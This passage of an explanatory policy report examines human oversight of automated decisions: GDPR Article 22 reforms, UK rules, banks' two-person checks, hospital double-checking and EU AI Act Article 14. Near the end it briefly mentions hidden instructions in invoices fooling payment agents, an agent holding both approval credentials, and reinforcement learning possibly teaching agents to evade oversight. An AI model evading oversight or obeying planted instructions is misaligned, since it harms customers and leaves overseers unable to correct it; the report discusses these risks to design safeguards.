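| GDPR today | A right not to be subject to such decisions, which the Court treats as a ban | If necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or with explicit consent |
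| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission, but only under listed conditions | The same three cases, but a contract decision can qualify even if a human could have made it |
| Council draft, May 2026 | The same right as today | The same three cases, with the point about human alternatives moved to a recital |
| UK law since February 2026 | Permission with safeguards | Generally, with tighter limits for sensitive data |

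The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) contains the Commission's wording, which would apply the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The lender would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, but not that automating it was. The credit union with forty applications a week could then use an agent as freely as a large online lender. Where automation is convenient but not strictly necessary, applicants would have a right to human intervention after the decision, if they asked for it, instead of a human decision.

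The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was more cautious. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the Council's February text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. In May the Council's Cypriot presidency circulated a new version of the article (Council of the EU, 2026), which kept the "right not to be subject" and the safeguards. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) explains that the Commission's point about human alternatives remained only in recital 38.

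Recital 38 would state that companies may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. When several automated methods work equally well, companies should choose the least intrusive. This comparison covers only automated methods, not a human decision-maker such as a loan officer. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the article itself, so a lender that relied on this one would have a good argument but could still lose.

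The next draft, in June, left both the article and the recital unchanged, according to a presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The note also lists the ways the draft simplifies the GDPR, from cookie banners to data breach reports. Automated decisions are not on the list, so the presidency apparently did not think its version of Article 22 changed much.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and Parliament still had none in late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Two of its committees share the file. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, leads the work in the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand,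 a Social Democrat who has been openly sceptical of the package, leads it in the civil liberties committee. In March, EU leaders called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*). Until the institutions agree, the 2018 version of Article 22 remains in force.

### The British replacement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A British lender no longer has to show that an automated refusal is necessary for a contract. It still needs a general legal ground for using the applicant's data, but most lenders can find one.

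Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already interpreted the old article similarly. Under its guidance on AI, reviewers should take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They should also weigh that recommendation against all the available data and any additional factors, so a clerk who routinely clicks "confirm" would not qualify.

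Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. If an agent considered our applicant's illness, its decision would generally require her explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision would have to serve a substantial public interest and also be either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. The British reform therefore changes little for her if she wants the agent to consider her illness.

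Under Article 22C, the lender must give people information about significant automated decisions about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. EU law also requires companies to disclose automated decision-making, but they often do so in a privacy notice that applicants see before they know the outcome. More people like our applicant might ask for a review if they received information about the decision after it had gone against them.

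Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. The regulations could provide that a clerk who spends five seconds on each file is not meaningfully involved. They could also provide that fairly light involvement is enough, which would take decisions made that way outside the safeguards.

### Should the law make automation easier?

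A human could make almost any decision a company now automates, if the company hired enough staff and its customers were willing to wait. If this possibility alone ruled out automation, the contract exception would cover almost nothing. That is a good reason to clarify "necessary", and Barczentewicz calls this the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. He wants the law to settle such questions because he thinks the data protection authorities interpret the GDPR too strictly. But he concedes the authorities' attitude may matter more than whether a rule appears in an article or a recital.

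He also objects that the Council's draft asks the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, to specify the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. The objection is weak because the GDPR already gives the Board that task.

Critics want to keep the current restriction. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission would make automated decisions easier, when the law now generally bans them. EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It adds that the EU is considering this change while weakening protections in the AI Act.

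EDRi's prediction about the default is plausible for decisions connected with a contract, because the Commission's wording would remove the main legal reason to keep a person involved. The effect would probably be larger in hiring than in online credit, where lenders can already argue that speed makes automation necessary. But the Commission did not propose to weaken the right to human intervention. If a company's reviews are a formality, that is already a problem under the existing exceptions, and the proposal would extend it to more people.

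The Commission says it does not intend to reduce protection. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, repeated in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). This claim is hard to verify because the Commission published the package without an impact assessment, which many governments criticised, according to the presidency's June note. Neither side can therefore cite an official estimate of how many decisions would pass from people to machines.

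Loosening the rule would do less harm if review on request worked well. Under the authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must also consider anything the applicant adds, so our applicant could explain her illness to someone who can still lend her the money.

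## How do banks' two-person rules work, and do two people catch more than one?

When data protection law entitles our applicant to human review, one reviewer is enough. Banks often apply a four-eyes rule, which requires two people. The second person is supposed to catch what the first one misses and prevent a dishonest employee from stealing without an accomplice. But bankers use the name for at least three rules, and one doesn't require anyone to look at a particular transaction.

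### Three rules with one name

Article 13 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive allows authorities to license a bank "only where at least two persons effectively direct the business". This keeps one executive from running the bank alone, but it doesn't require either person to see any loan applications.

Germany also has a two-person rule for lending, set out in the *Annotated text of the Minimum Requirements for Risk Management (MaRisk)* (2021) from BaFin, the country's financial supervisor. A loan needs one vote from the front office, which finds customers and benefits from new business, and one from a back office that is independent of sales. If they disagree, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the decision to someone more senior. The two offices are normally kept separate up to the management board, so that the head of sales can't overrule the risk department.

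A loan doesn't need the second vote if the bank classes it as irrelevant to its overall risk. Each bank sets its own threshold, and BaFin gives standardised retail lending as a typical example. A German bank would probably need two votes to lend €15 million for a warehouse, but only one for our applicant's van. The rule exists to protect the bank, which no single van loan can endanger. It therefore doesn't require a second vote for the kind of high-volume decision that lenders are most likely to hand to an AI agent. A 2026 draft would also make it easier for small banks to relax the separation of departments for low-risk loans, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

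For payments, one employee typically enters the details and another releases the money. Bankers call them the maker and the checker.

| Rule | What the two people do | Legal status | Does it apply to each transaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directors | Run the bank together | EU directive, which member states put into national law | No |
| Two votes on a loan | Sales and risk departments each agree to lend | Supervisory circular that interprets a German statute | Yes, except for loans the bank classes as low-risk |
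| Entry and release | One employee enters a payment and another releases it | Mostly internal practice, under a general duty to have sound controls | Usually, or above an amount the bank chooses |

According to RegAlert's *Minimum Requirements for Risk Management*, BaFin issued the 2024 version of its circular under section 25a of the German Banking Act. That section requires a bank to organise its business properly. A loan approved on a single vote is still valid, but BaFin can order the bank to change its procedures.

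### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose a reviewer blocks 70% of the wrong payments that reach her. This is her catch rate, *d*, and she misses the remaining 1 − *d*, or 30%. If a second reviewer is equally good and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, both miss the same payment 30% of 30% of the time, which is 9%. Together they catch

1 − (1 − *d*)² = 91%.

The formula can also be written as *d* + *d*(1 − *d*), where the second term is what the second reviewer adds, here 21 percentage points. She would add the most, 25 points, if each reviewer caught half the errors, and only 9 points if each caught 90%.

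Two reviewers in the same office usually make related mistakes. They had the same training and are tired at the same time of day, and some errors are hard for anyone to see. If each reviewer alone catches a share *d* of errors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, the second reviewer raises the share caught by only (1 − ρ) × *d*(1 − *d*). When ρ is 0, they miss errors independently, and when it is 1, they miss the same errors, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

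| Each reviewer's catch rate | Two reviewers, independent | Two reviewers, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 91% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 94.5% |

A shared screen can create this correlation. For example, an AI agent might prepare payments to suppliers, and in 20 of every 100 wrong payments the mistake might be in an account number that the approval screen doesn't show. A reviewer who catches seven eighths of the other 80 catches 70% of all the wrong payments. A second, equally good reviewer at the same screen would raise this to about 79%, and adding more reviewers could never raise it above 80%. The company would do better to show one reviewer the supplier's original invoice.

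Having a second reviewer may also make both careless, because each can assume that the other will look properly. If each one's catch rate falls from 70% to 45%, the company pays two people who together catch slightly less than the 70% that one careful reviewer caught alone, even if their misses are still independent.

A second veto also blocks more good transactions. If each reviewer wrongly stops 2% of sound payments, one reviewer stops 200 in 10,000 and two independent reviewers stop 396. A wrongly stopped payment usually means a short delay, but extra refusals matter more when the decision depends on judgement. If two loan officers must both agree, and each has a 60% chance of deciding that our applicant's illness shouldn't count against her, her chance of getting the loan falls to 36%. A four-eyes rule on lending therefore favours refusal. A legislator who wants to protect applicants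 could require the second person only for refusals.

### Two mistakes at Citi

In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan of about $1.8 billion to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, which repaid the loan's principal three years early. Three people had approved the transaction in what is called a six-eyes check.

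Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan described the error in his 2021 ruling. Revlon was moving some lenders into a new loan, and Citibank's software could pay them their interest only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To redirect the principal to an internal account, staff had to fill in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The contractor who entered the payment filled in only "principal". A second contractor checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager approved it with the words "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash", meaning the internal account.

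All three believed that the one field was enough, contrary to the bank's manual. Because they shared this belief, rechecking the entry could not correct it. The software did warn that money would leave the bank, but the interest was supposed to leave and the warning gave no amount, so nothing in it was unexpected. If each of them had independently caught 70% of errors, the three together would have caught 97%, but for this error they were little better than one person.

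Citibank found the mistake the next day, but ten investment firms refused to return about $500 million. Furman ruled for them in 2021, and an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022. The bank settled with all ten that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

In April 2024, the bank's parent, Citigroup, mistakenly credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that a sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared the payments, but they remained stuck, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

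A second employee, assigned to check the transaction, missed the error too. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the payment 90 minutes after it posted. Citigroup reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank because the transfer was between two of its own ledger accounts, and the bank said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

The third employee may have been no more careful than the second, who had to notice a wrong number in a form, probably after many correct forms. The third was looking at balances, where an extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook, and did not depend on either colleague's judgement of the entry. A simple program that holds any payment larger than the bank's total assets would have done better than either the second or the third employee. Citigroup drew a similar conclusion and said it would keep replacing manual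 processes and automating controls.

These cases don't show how often two-person checks fail, because the payments that a second employee stops rarely make the news. Gandel and Franklin found that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, but banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no good figure for the industry.

### Are two people harder to bribe?

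Governments and anti-corruption organisations have also long recommended four-eyes rules as a way to prevent dishonesty. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich and found that the rule made corruption more common.

In his game, one player could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who kept the bribe could then do the briber a favour or do nothing in return. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders. Everybody played ten rounds with the same partners.

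Some sessions had one official and others had two who decided together. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choices and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if that failed too, the honest option applied, so either official could veto the deal. If single officials go along with a quarter of deals, two who decide independently at the same rate should let through only about 6%.

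Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two, and 42% when the two had to split the bribe. Pairs were more willing than individuals to grant a favour in return for a large bribe, and their messages were mostly about profit. They seem to have worked out together that a briber who got what he paid for would pay again. A lone official was more likely to keep the bribe and do nothing in return, which was better for the public.

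The experiment left out much of what makes two-person rules work in a bank, where a clerk who suggests theft to a colleague risks being reported and sacked. But the result shows how wrong the independence assumption can be when two people talk and share an interest. Talking may not be the main cause. In a student paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) compared pairs of potential bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who couldn't, and found no significant difference.

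Other experimenters put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree on the bribe. This made no difference when participants played only once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's pairs of officials also played repeatedly, with the opposite result. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that two people are either more honest or less honest than one. It gives banks some reason to change who works with whom, since Schikora's officials had ten rounds to build a profitable relationship.

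### What hospitals know about double-checking

Hospitals have studied two-person checks of ordinary work more closely than banks have, because many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient gets it. Observers for Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared what the observers saw with the patients' records to find errors.

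Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses checked only 36 of them (1%) fully independently. About 93% got a "primed" check, in which the first nurse told the second something that could influence her, such as the calculated dose. The remaining checks were incomplete or didn't happen. The researchers found no significant difference in errors between doses with a complete double-check and doses without one.

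That finding is weak evidence about independent checks, because there were only 36 of them. It is better evidence of what happens when an organisation orders double-checking. The nurses mostly followed the rule, spending an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, but they mostly made primed checks, the kind least likely to help. A loan officer who reads "the agent recommends refusal" before she opens the file is also making a primed check.

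Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. Perhaps nurses check better when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it. But the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful to begin with, so the study can't prove that the checks made the difference.

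Other research is similarly inconclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. Most studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check items, and only 48% checked the dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses don't complete these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not prove that anyone checked independently.

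A law that requires only two signatures will probably also produce checks primed by the first person's answer. To prevent this, it would have to specify what each person examines and, preferably, require the second person to reach her own answer before seeing the first one's. The EU AI Act comes closer to this by requiring two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately.

### Can an AI agent be one of the two?

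An AI agent cannot be one of the two people who direct a bank. Article 13 requires "persons", and under the directive, members of the management body are also expected to have a good reputation, enough experience and enough time for the job. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Amendment of Directive 2013/36/EU as regards supervisory powers* (2024), also defines the senior managers below them as "natural persons".

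Lending is less clear because BaFin assigns the two votes to departments. A bank might argue that its risk department can vote through an agent, much as it already relies on scoring models. That argument is weak for a large loan, because the second vote is meant to make somebody with no interest in the sale reach a judgement and defend it. A more likely problem is that the bank formally complies, with two people signing, but has one agent write both the sales department's case for the loan and the risk department's assessment, so it gets only one analysis.

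For payments, banks are largely free to let software enter a transaction, check it or do both. Whether they should depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the other reviewer's. Suppose a person catches 70% of wrong payments and a checking agent catches 90%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 97%. Two agents at 90% each would catch 99% if their misses were independent, but only about 94% if their misses had a correlation of 0.6. In that case, pairing an agent with the person would catch more wrong payments than pairing it with a second agent, even though the person catches fewer alone.

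Agents built on similar models probably share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one widely used test, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A fraudster can't bribe an agent but can hide instructions to it in an invoice, and instructions that fool the agent entering the payment may well fool a second copy of the agent that checks it.

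The person's advantage disappears if she sees only what the agent shows her. An agent that has misread a supplier's account number will repeat the wrong number in its summary, so the summary will look consistent. To check the payment independently, she needs the invoice itself, perhaps the supplier's phone number, and a login that the agent can't use. If the agent holds both the maker's and the checker's credentials, the bank's records will show two approvals for a payment that no second reviewer examined.

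Reversing the roles may work better, with a person entering the payment and the agent checking it. Software doesn't get bored, and it would easily have caught Citigroup's 15 zeros. The employee also still makes the decision to pay, instead of just confirming it. But the bank loses most of the savings that made it want an agent, so banks will probably do this mainly for large or unusual payments.

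### What have financial supervisors said about agents?

Supervisors have so far mostly told firms to consider where a person should be involved, without specifying where. *GenAI*, from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, lists three risks: agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval", agents that exceed their authority, and reasoning that is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. The text is part of FINRA's December 2025 annual report, in which agents were a new subject, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

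None of this is a new rule, because FINRA's rule 3110 already requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, whatever technology it uses. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert later described agents that FINRA's member firms were exploring, including some that detect fraud, monitor trading or place trades themselves. He said his observations created no new requirements either. A person could plausibly approve each fraud report, but not each order from a fast trading agent. For that kind of agent, firms depend on preset limits and the power to stop it.

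The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act with existing banking law in November 2025. It focused on credit scoring, found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The older two-person rules therefore remain unchanged, including the exemption for small loans.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, went further on 7 October 2026 by issuing guidelines on managing AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and expressly include AI agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the date the oversight requirements take effect. A separate framework for individual actions, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, sets out how an agent gets authority to act, what triggers human oversight and what the institution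 records at each decision, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. The industry developed it under one of the authority's programmes, and Fintech News Singapore describes it as a "potential approach", so banks need not adopt it.

*AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in July 2026, predicts that financial services will move from being led by humans to being continuous and delegated to AI. Slaughter and May reports that the review still found the existing framework broadly adequate for now and proposed no separate AI rulebook. The law firm TLT says firms that use AI to fight fraud should be able to show that they keep meaningful human control where decisions affect fairness, accountability or harm to customers.

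The review also leaves the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI. It requires a bank to name a senior manager for each important area of its business, and the authority can fine or ban her if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. She doesn't have to approve any payment herself. But if an agent sends money to the wrong people after two employees approved every transfer by relying on the same summary, she may have to explain why she considered that check reasonable.

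## What must a human overseer be able to do under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of certain AI systems to design them so that a person can watch them run, understand what they are doing and step in. It seldom requires that person's approval, unlike a bank rule that holds a payment until a second employee releases it.

The act is mainly a product safety law. The provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, must build it safely. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must use it properly. If our lender buys its loan agent from a software company, the lender is the deployer. If it builds the agent itself, it is probably both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, as one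 way to become a provider.

### Which systems need an overseer, and from when?

The oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others have uses listed under eight headings in Annex III of the act, including education, employment, policing and essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the essential services heading covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud.

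The lender's agent scores applicants, so it is high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk, according to William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services*. The overseer's powers must therefore also cover the contracts the agent issues and the money it pays out. Under the fraud exception, a separate system used only to detect forged payslips might not need its own overseer. The agent that assesses and refuses applicants would still need one, even when it acts on a forgery alert.

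A lender can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding a clerk to the process. The draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a person really makes the decision.

Many other decisions by AI agents fall outside the oversight rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories and matches their actions to the laws they trigger. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk. Agents that pay suppliers' invoices, refund customers, or write and deploy code normally aren't, though an invoice agent is high-risk if it also assesses somebody's creditworthiness. An agent that can delete a company's database may therefore need no overseer under the act, even if the data can't be recovered.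 Legislators based the high-risk category on sensitive subjects and gave little weight to whether an action can be undone.

The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, only days before the original deadline, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* recounts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

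| Type of high-risk system | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | Credit scoring, recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products | AI that controls a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A provider that replaces the language model inside its agent every few months may struggle to rely on the exemption for long.

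### What does Article 14 require?

Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This aim doesn't include protecting the lender's profits, so an overseer who watches only for bad debts is not providing the oversight that Article 14 requires. She would also have to notice, for instance, if the agent refused women more often than men with similar finances.

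Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a ten-minute delay before each payout so that an officer can cancel it, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as an hourly check of the refusal rate. It can also do both.

The fourth paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists in general terms what the overseer must be able to do. The loan example shows what each ability could involve.

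| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could take at the lender |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The overseer knows that the agent handles irregular income badly, and sees refusals broken down by type of employment |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output | Training, and perhaps test files with deliberate errors |
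| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 580 predicts and how uncertain the prediction is |
| (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can take the van buyer's file away from the agent and lend to her |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt new contracts without stranding borrowers whose contracts the agent has already issued |

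The last ability, halting the agent safely, requires more than a stop button. If the overseer stops the agent after it has issued a contract but before it has paid out, the lender owes money that it isn't sending, and the borrower may already have promised that money to a van dealer. A safe halt might mean that the agent takes no new applications while employees complete the agreed payouts by hand. The provider has to work out how to halt safely at every step where someone might press the button.

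All five abilities are qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", and none of them involves approving each decision. A provider may build in prior approval because the risks warrant it, but it can often comply by giving the overseer the power to stop the system. The paragraph also requires only that the overseer be able to do these things. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors she must catch or specify how often she must check the system.

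That makes compliance easier to document than to measure. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. Its seven checks for human oversight include confirming that an operator can take over and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. All seven verify that a procedure or feature exists, but none tests whether overseers notice mistakes. For robustness, the paper includes practical tests, such as subjecting the system to extreme loads. An assessor could test oversight similarly by giving the lender's staff wrong refusals and counting how many they reverse.

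### When do two people have to approve first?

Article 14(5) is the main exception to this approach. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

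Suppose a stadium uses such a system, where the law allows it, to find fans whom a court has banned. If the system matches a visitor to the list, the stadium can't turn him away on that basis until two employees have each compared the images and confirmed the match. If only one employee is available, he gets in. This requirement reduces false accusations, but it also causes delays and missed matches. If employees only had the power to stop the system, guards could act on every match that nobody cancelled in time.

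EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception is large because police forces and border guards are among the most likely users of these systems, and their mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26(10) still generally requires them to get authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects "solely" on the system's output, so one person must still take part. The disputes over the word "solely" in data protection law are likely to recur here.

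### What does the lender have to add?

Article 14 mostly binds providers, but a stop button is useless if nobody is there to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the lender. The lender must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

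"Authority" matters most in this list. An employee who needs her manager's permission to halt the agent doesn't have it. "Support" may matter almost as much, since an overseer with authority over twenty agents and no time to examine any of them is little better able to intervene. But the act sets no maximum number of systems per overseer, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

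A financial institution that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance is treated as having met the duty to monitor. Those rules exist largely to keep banks financially sound, and a bank can refuse loans to thousands of creditworthy people without endangering itself. This concession would be harmless only if supervisors interpreted the rules with applicants in mind.

If oversight fails, the authorities can fine the provider or the deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The overseer might lose her job, but the act does not make her an answerable person with personal liability comparable to a director's. This makes it less attractive for a company to hire an overseer simply to take the blame.

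### Does a power to stop protect people better than a person in the chain?

Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as a test of whether a person was present in the chain of decisions, which an inattentive employee could pass. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so an unprepared or powerless employee doesn't satisfy it.

The comparison somewhat favours Article 14 because it sets good oversight against the weakest form of human decision. Authorities and courts already refuse to count a token review as a human decision under Article 22. The two articles therefore differ less in whether the person must be effective than in the person's role, which is to decide individual cases under Article 22 and to supervise the system under Article 14.

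An overseer with a dashboard sees quite different things from an officer who reads one file at a time. Suppose the agent decides 2,000 applications a day and normally refuses 30%, or 600. If applications are independent, the daily number of refusals varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 20. If a faulty data feed pushes refusals to 900, the overseer should notice well before the day is over, while the officer might take longer.

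Now suppose the agent starts refusing ten more people a day because illness interrupted their income, as it did our applicant's. Daily refusals rise to 610, which is within the normal range, so the dashboard shows nothing unusual. After a month, the extra 300 refusals might stand out if the mix of applicants stayed the same. An officer who reads the files could recognise the problem in the first such file. The power to stop the agent works best against sudden, widespread failures, while a person in the decision chain is better placed to catch rare errors that are obvious from the file, provided she reads it.

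Monitoring an agent is also harder than it seems. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation often leaves people with the harder parts of a job but takes away the practice that would prepare them for those parts. A loan officer who no longer makes lending decisions may gradually lose the ability to recognize the agent's bad ones.

The lender could have the same officer approve payouts and oversee the agent, which would keep her skills fresh. Baum and Laux warn that she would then be supervising a process she is part of, which creates conflicts of interest. Where a company cannot avoid this, they recommend a second layer of oversight, in which someone who approves nothing looks for patterns across many cases. That seems right for the lender too, because the officer and the second overseer would catch different failures.

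Under the usual exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR, the applicant can put her case to a person and contest the result. Article 14 of the AI Act gives her neither right. Article 86 of the Act lets her ask the lender to explain the system's role in an adverse decision and the main reasons for it, even if a person made the final choice, but it doesn't entitle her to a new decision.

Lenders will have to comply with both laws, so Article 14 would be a poor reason to weaken Article 22. If the EU adopts the proposed GDPR changes before December 2027, lenders could automate more decisions while the AI Act's oversight rules do not yet apply to them.

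### Why do agents strain the rule?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the act makes assumptions that do not hold for AI agents, namely that a system has clear boundaries when someone starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that providers and deployers have distinct roles. The paper also finds the act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

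Agents' speed makes them difficult to oversee. An agent that completes a loan in minutes may take hundreds of small steps, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending an email. If a person has to follow each step, the lender gains little from using the agent. If she checks only daily totals, she may learn of a mistake after the money has gone. Article 14 requires stronger oversight for more autonomous systems, but their autonomy also makes close oversight more laborious.

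Harm may also build up from steps that each look harmless. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal is defensible, but after some months the agent has cut a student off from supervision. No single refusal would obviously have led the research leader to press stop. Gardhouse and her co-authors describe a real case on a smaller scale, in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money over a month through many poor decisions, including selling metal cubes below cost and granting discounts to employees who asked for them.

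The power to "reverse" an output in Article 14(4)(d) works for a refusal but not for a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn. The provider could delay irreversible actions long enough for someone to cancel them, and a sufficiently long delay begins to resemble prior approval. But the payment would still go through if the officer did nothing, so she has to be watching for it during the delay.

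The act classifies systems by their intended purpose, but a general-purpose agent may have no fixed one. The same agent can book flights and rank job applicants. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft, such a system can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider therefore has good reason to forbid credit scoring in its terms. A lender that uses the agent for scoring anyway can legally become the provider, and would then have to design oversight for a system whose inner workings it may not know.

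Nannini and colleagues add two problems that come from the agent's own behaviour. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, could teach an agent to avoid oversight that hinders it. An agent's behaviour can also drift as it accumulates memories and responds to feedback. If the provider did not plan for such a change, the agent may count as substantially modified, which can require a new assessment. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently meet the act's requirements.

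This finding does not rule out all high-risk agents. The lender could stop its agent from carrying memories between applications, record which version handled each case, and test every new version before using it. The agent would adapt less, but a lender has little need for a credit agent that revises its own lending standards.

### Could people oversee an agent before it acts?

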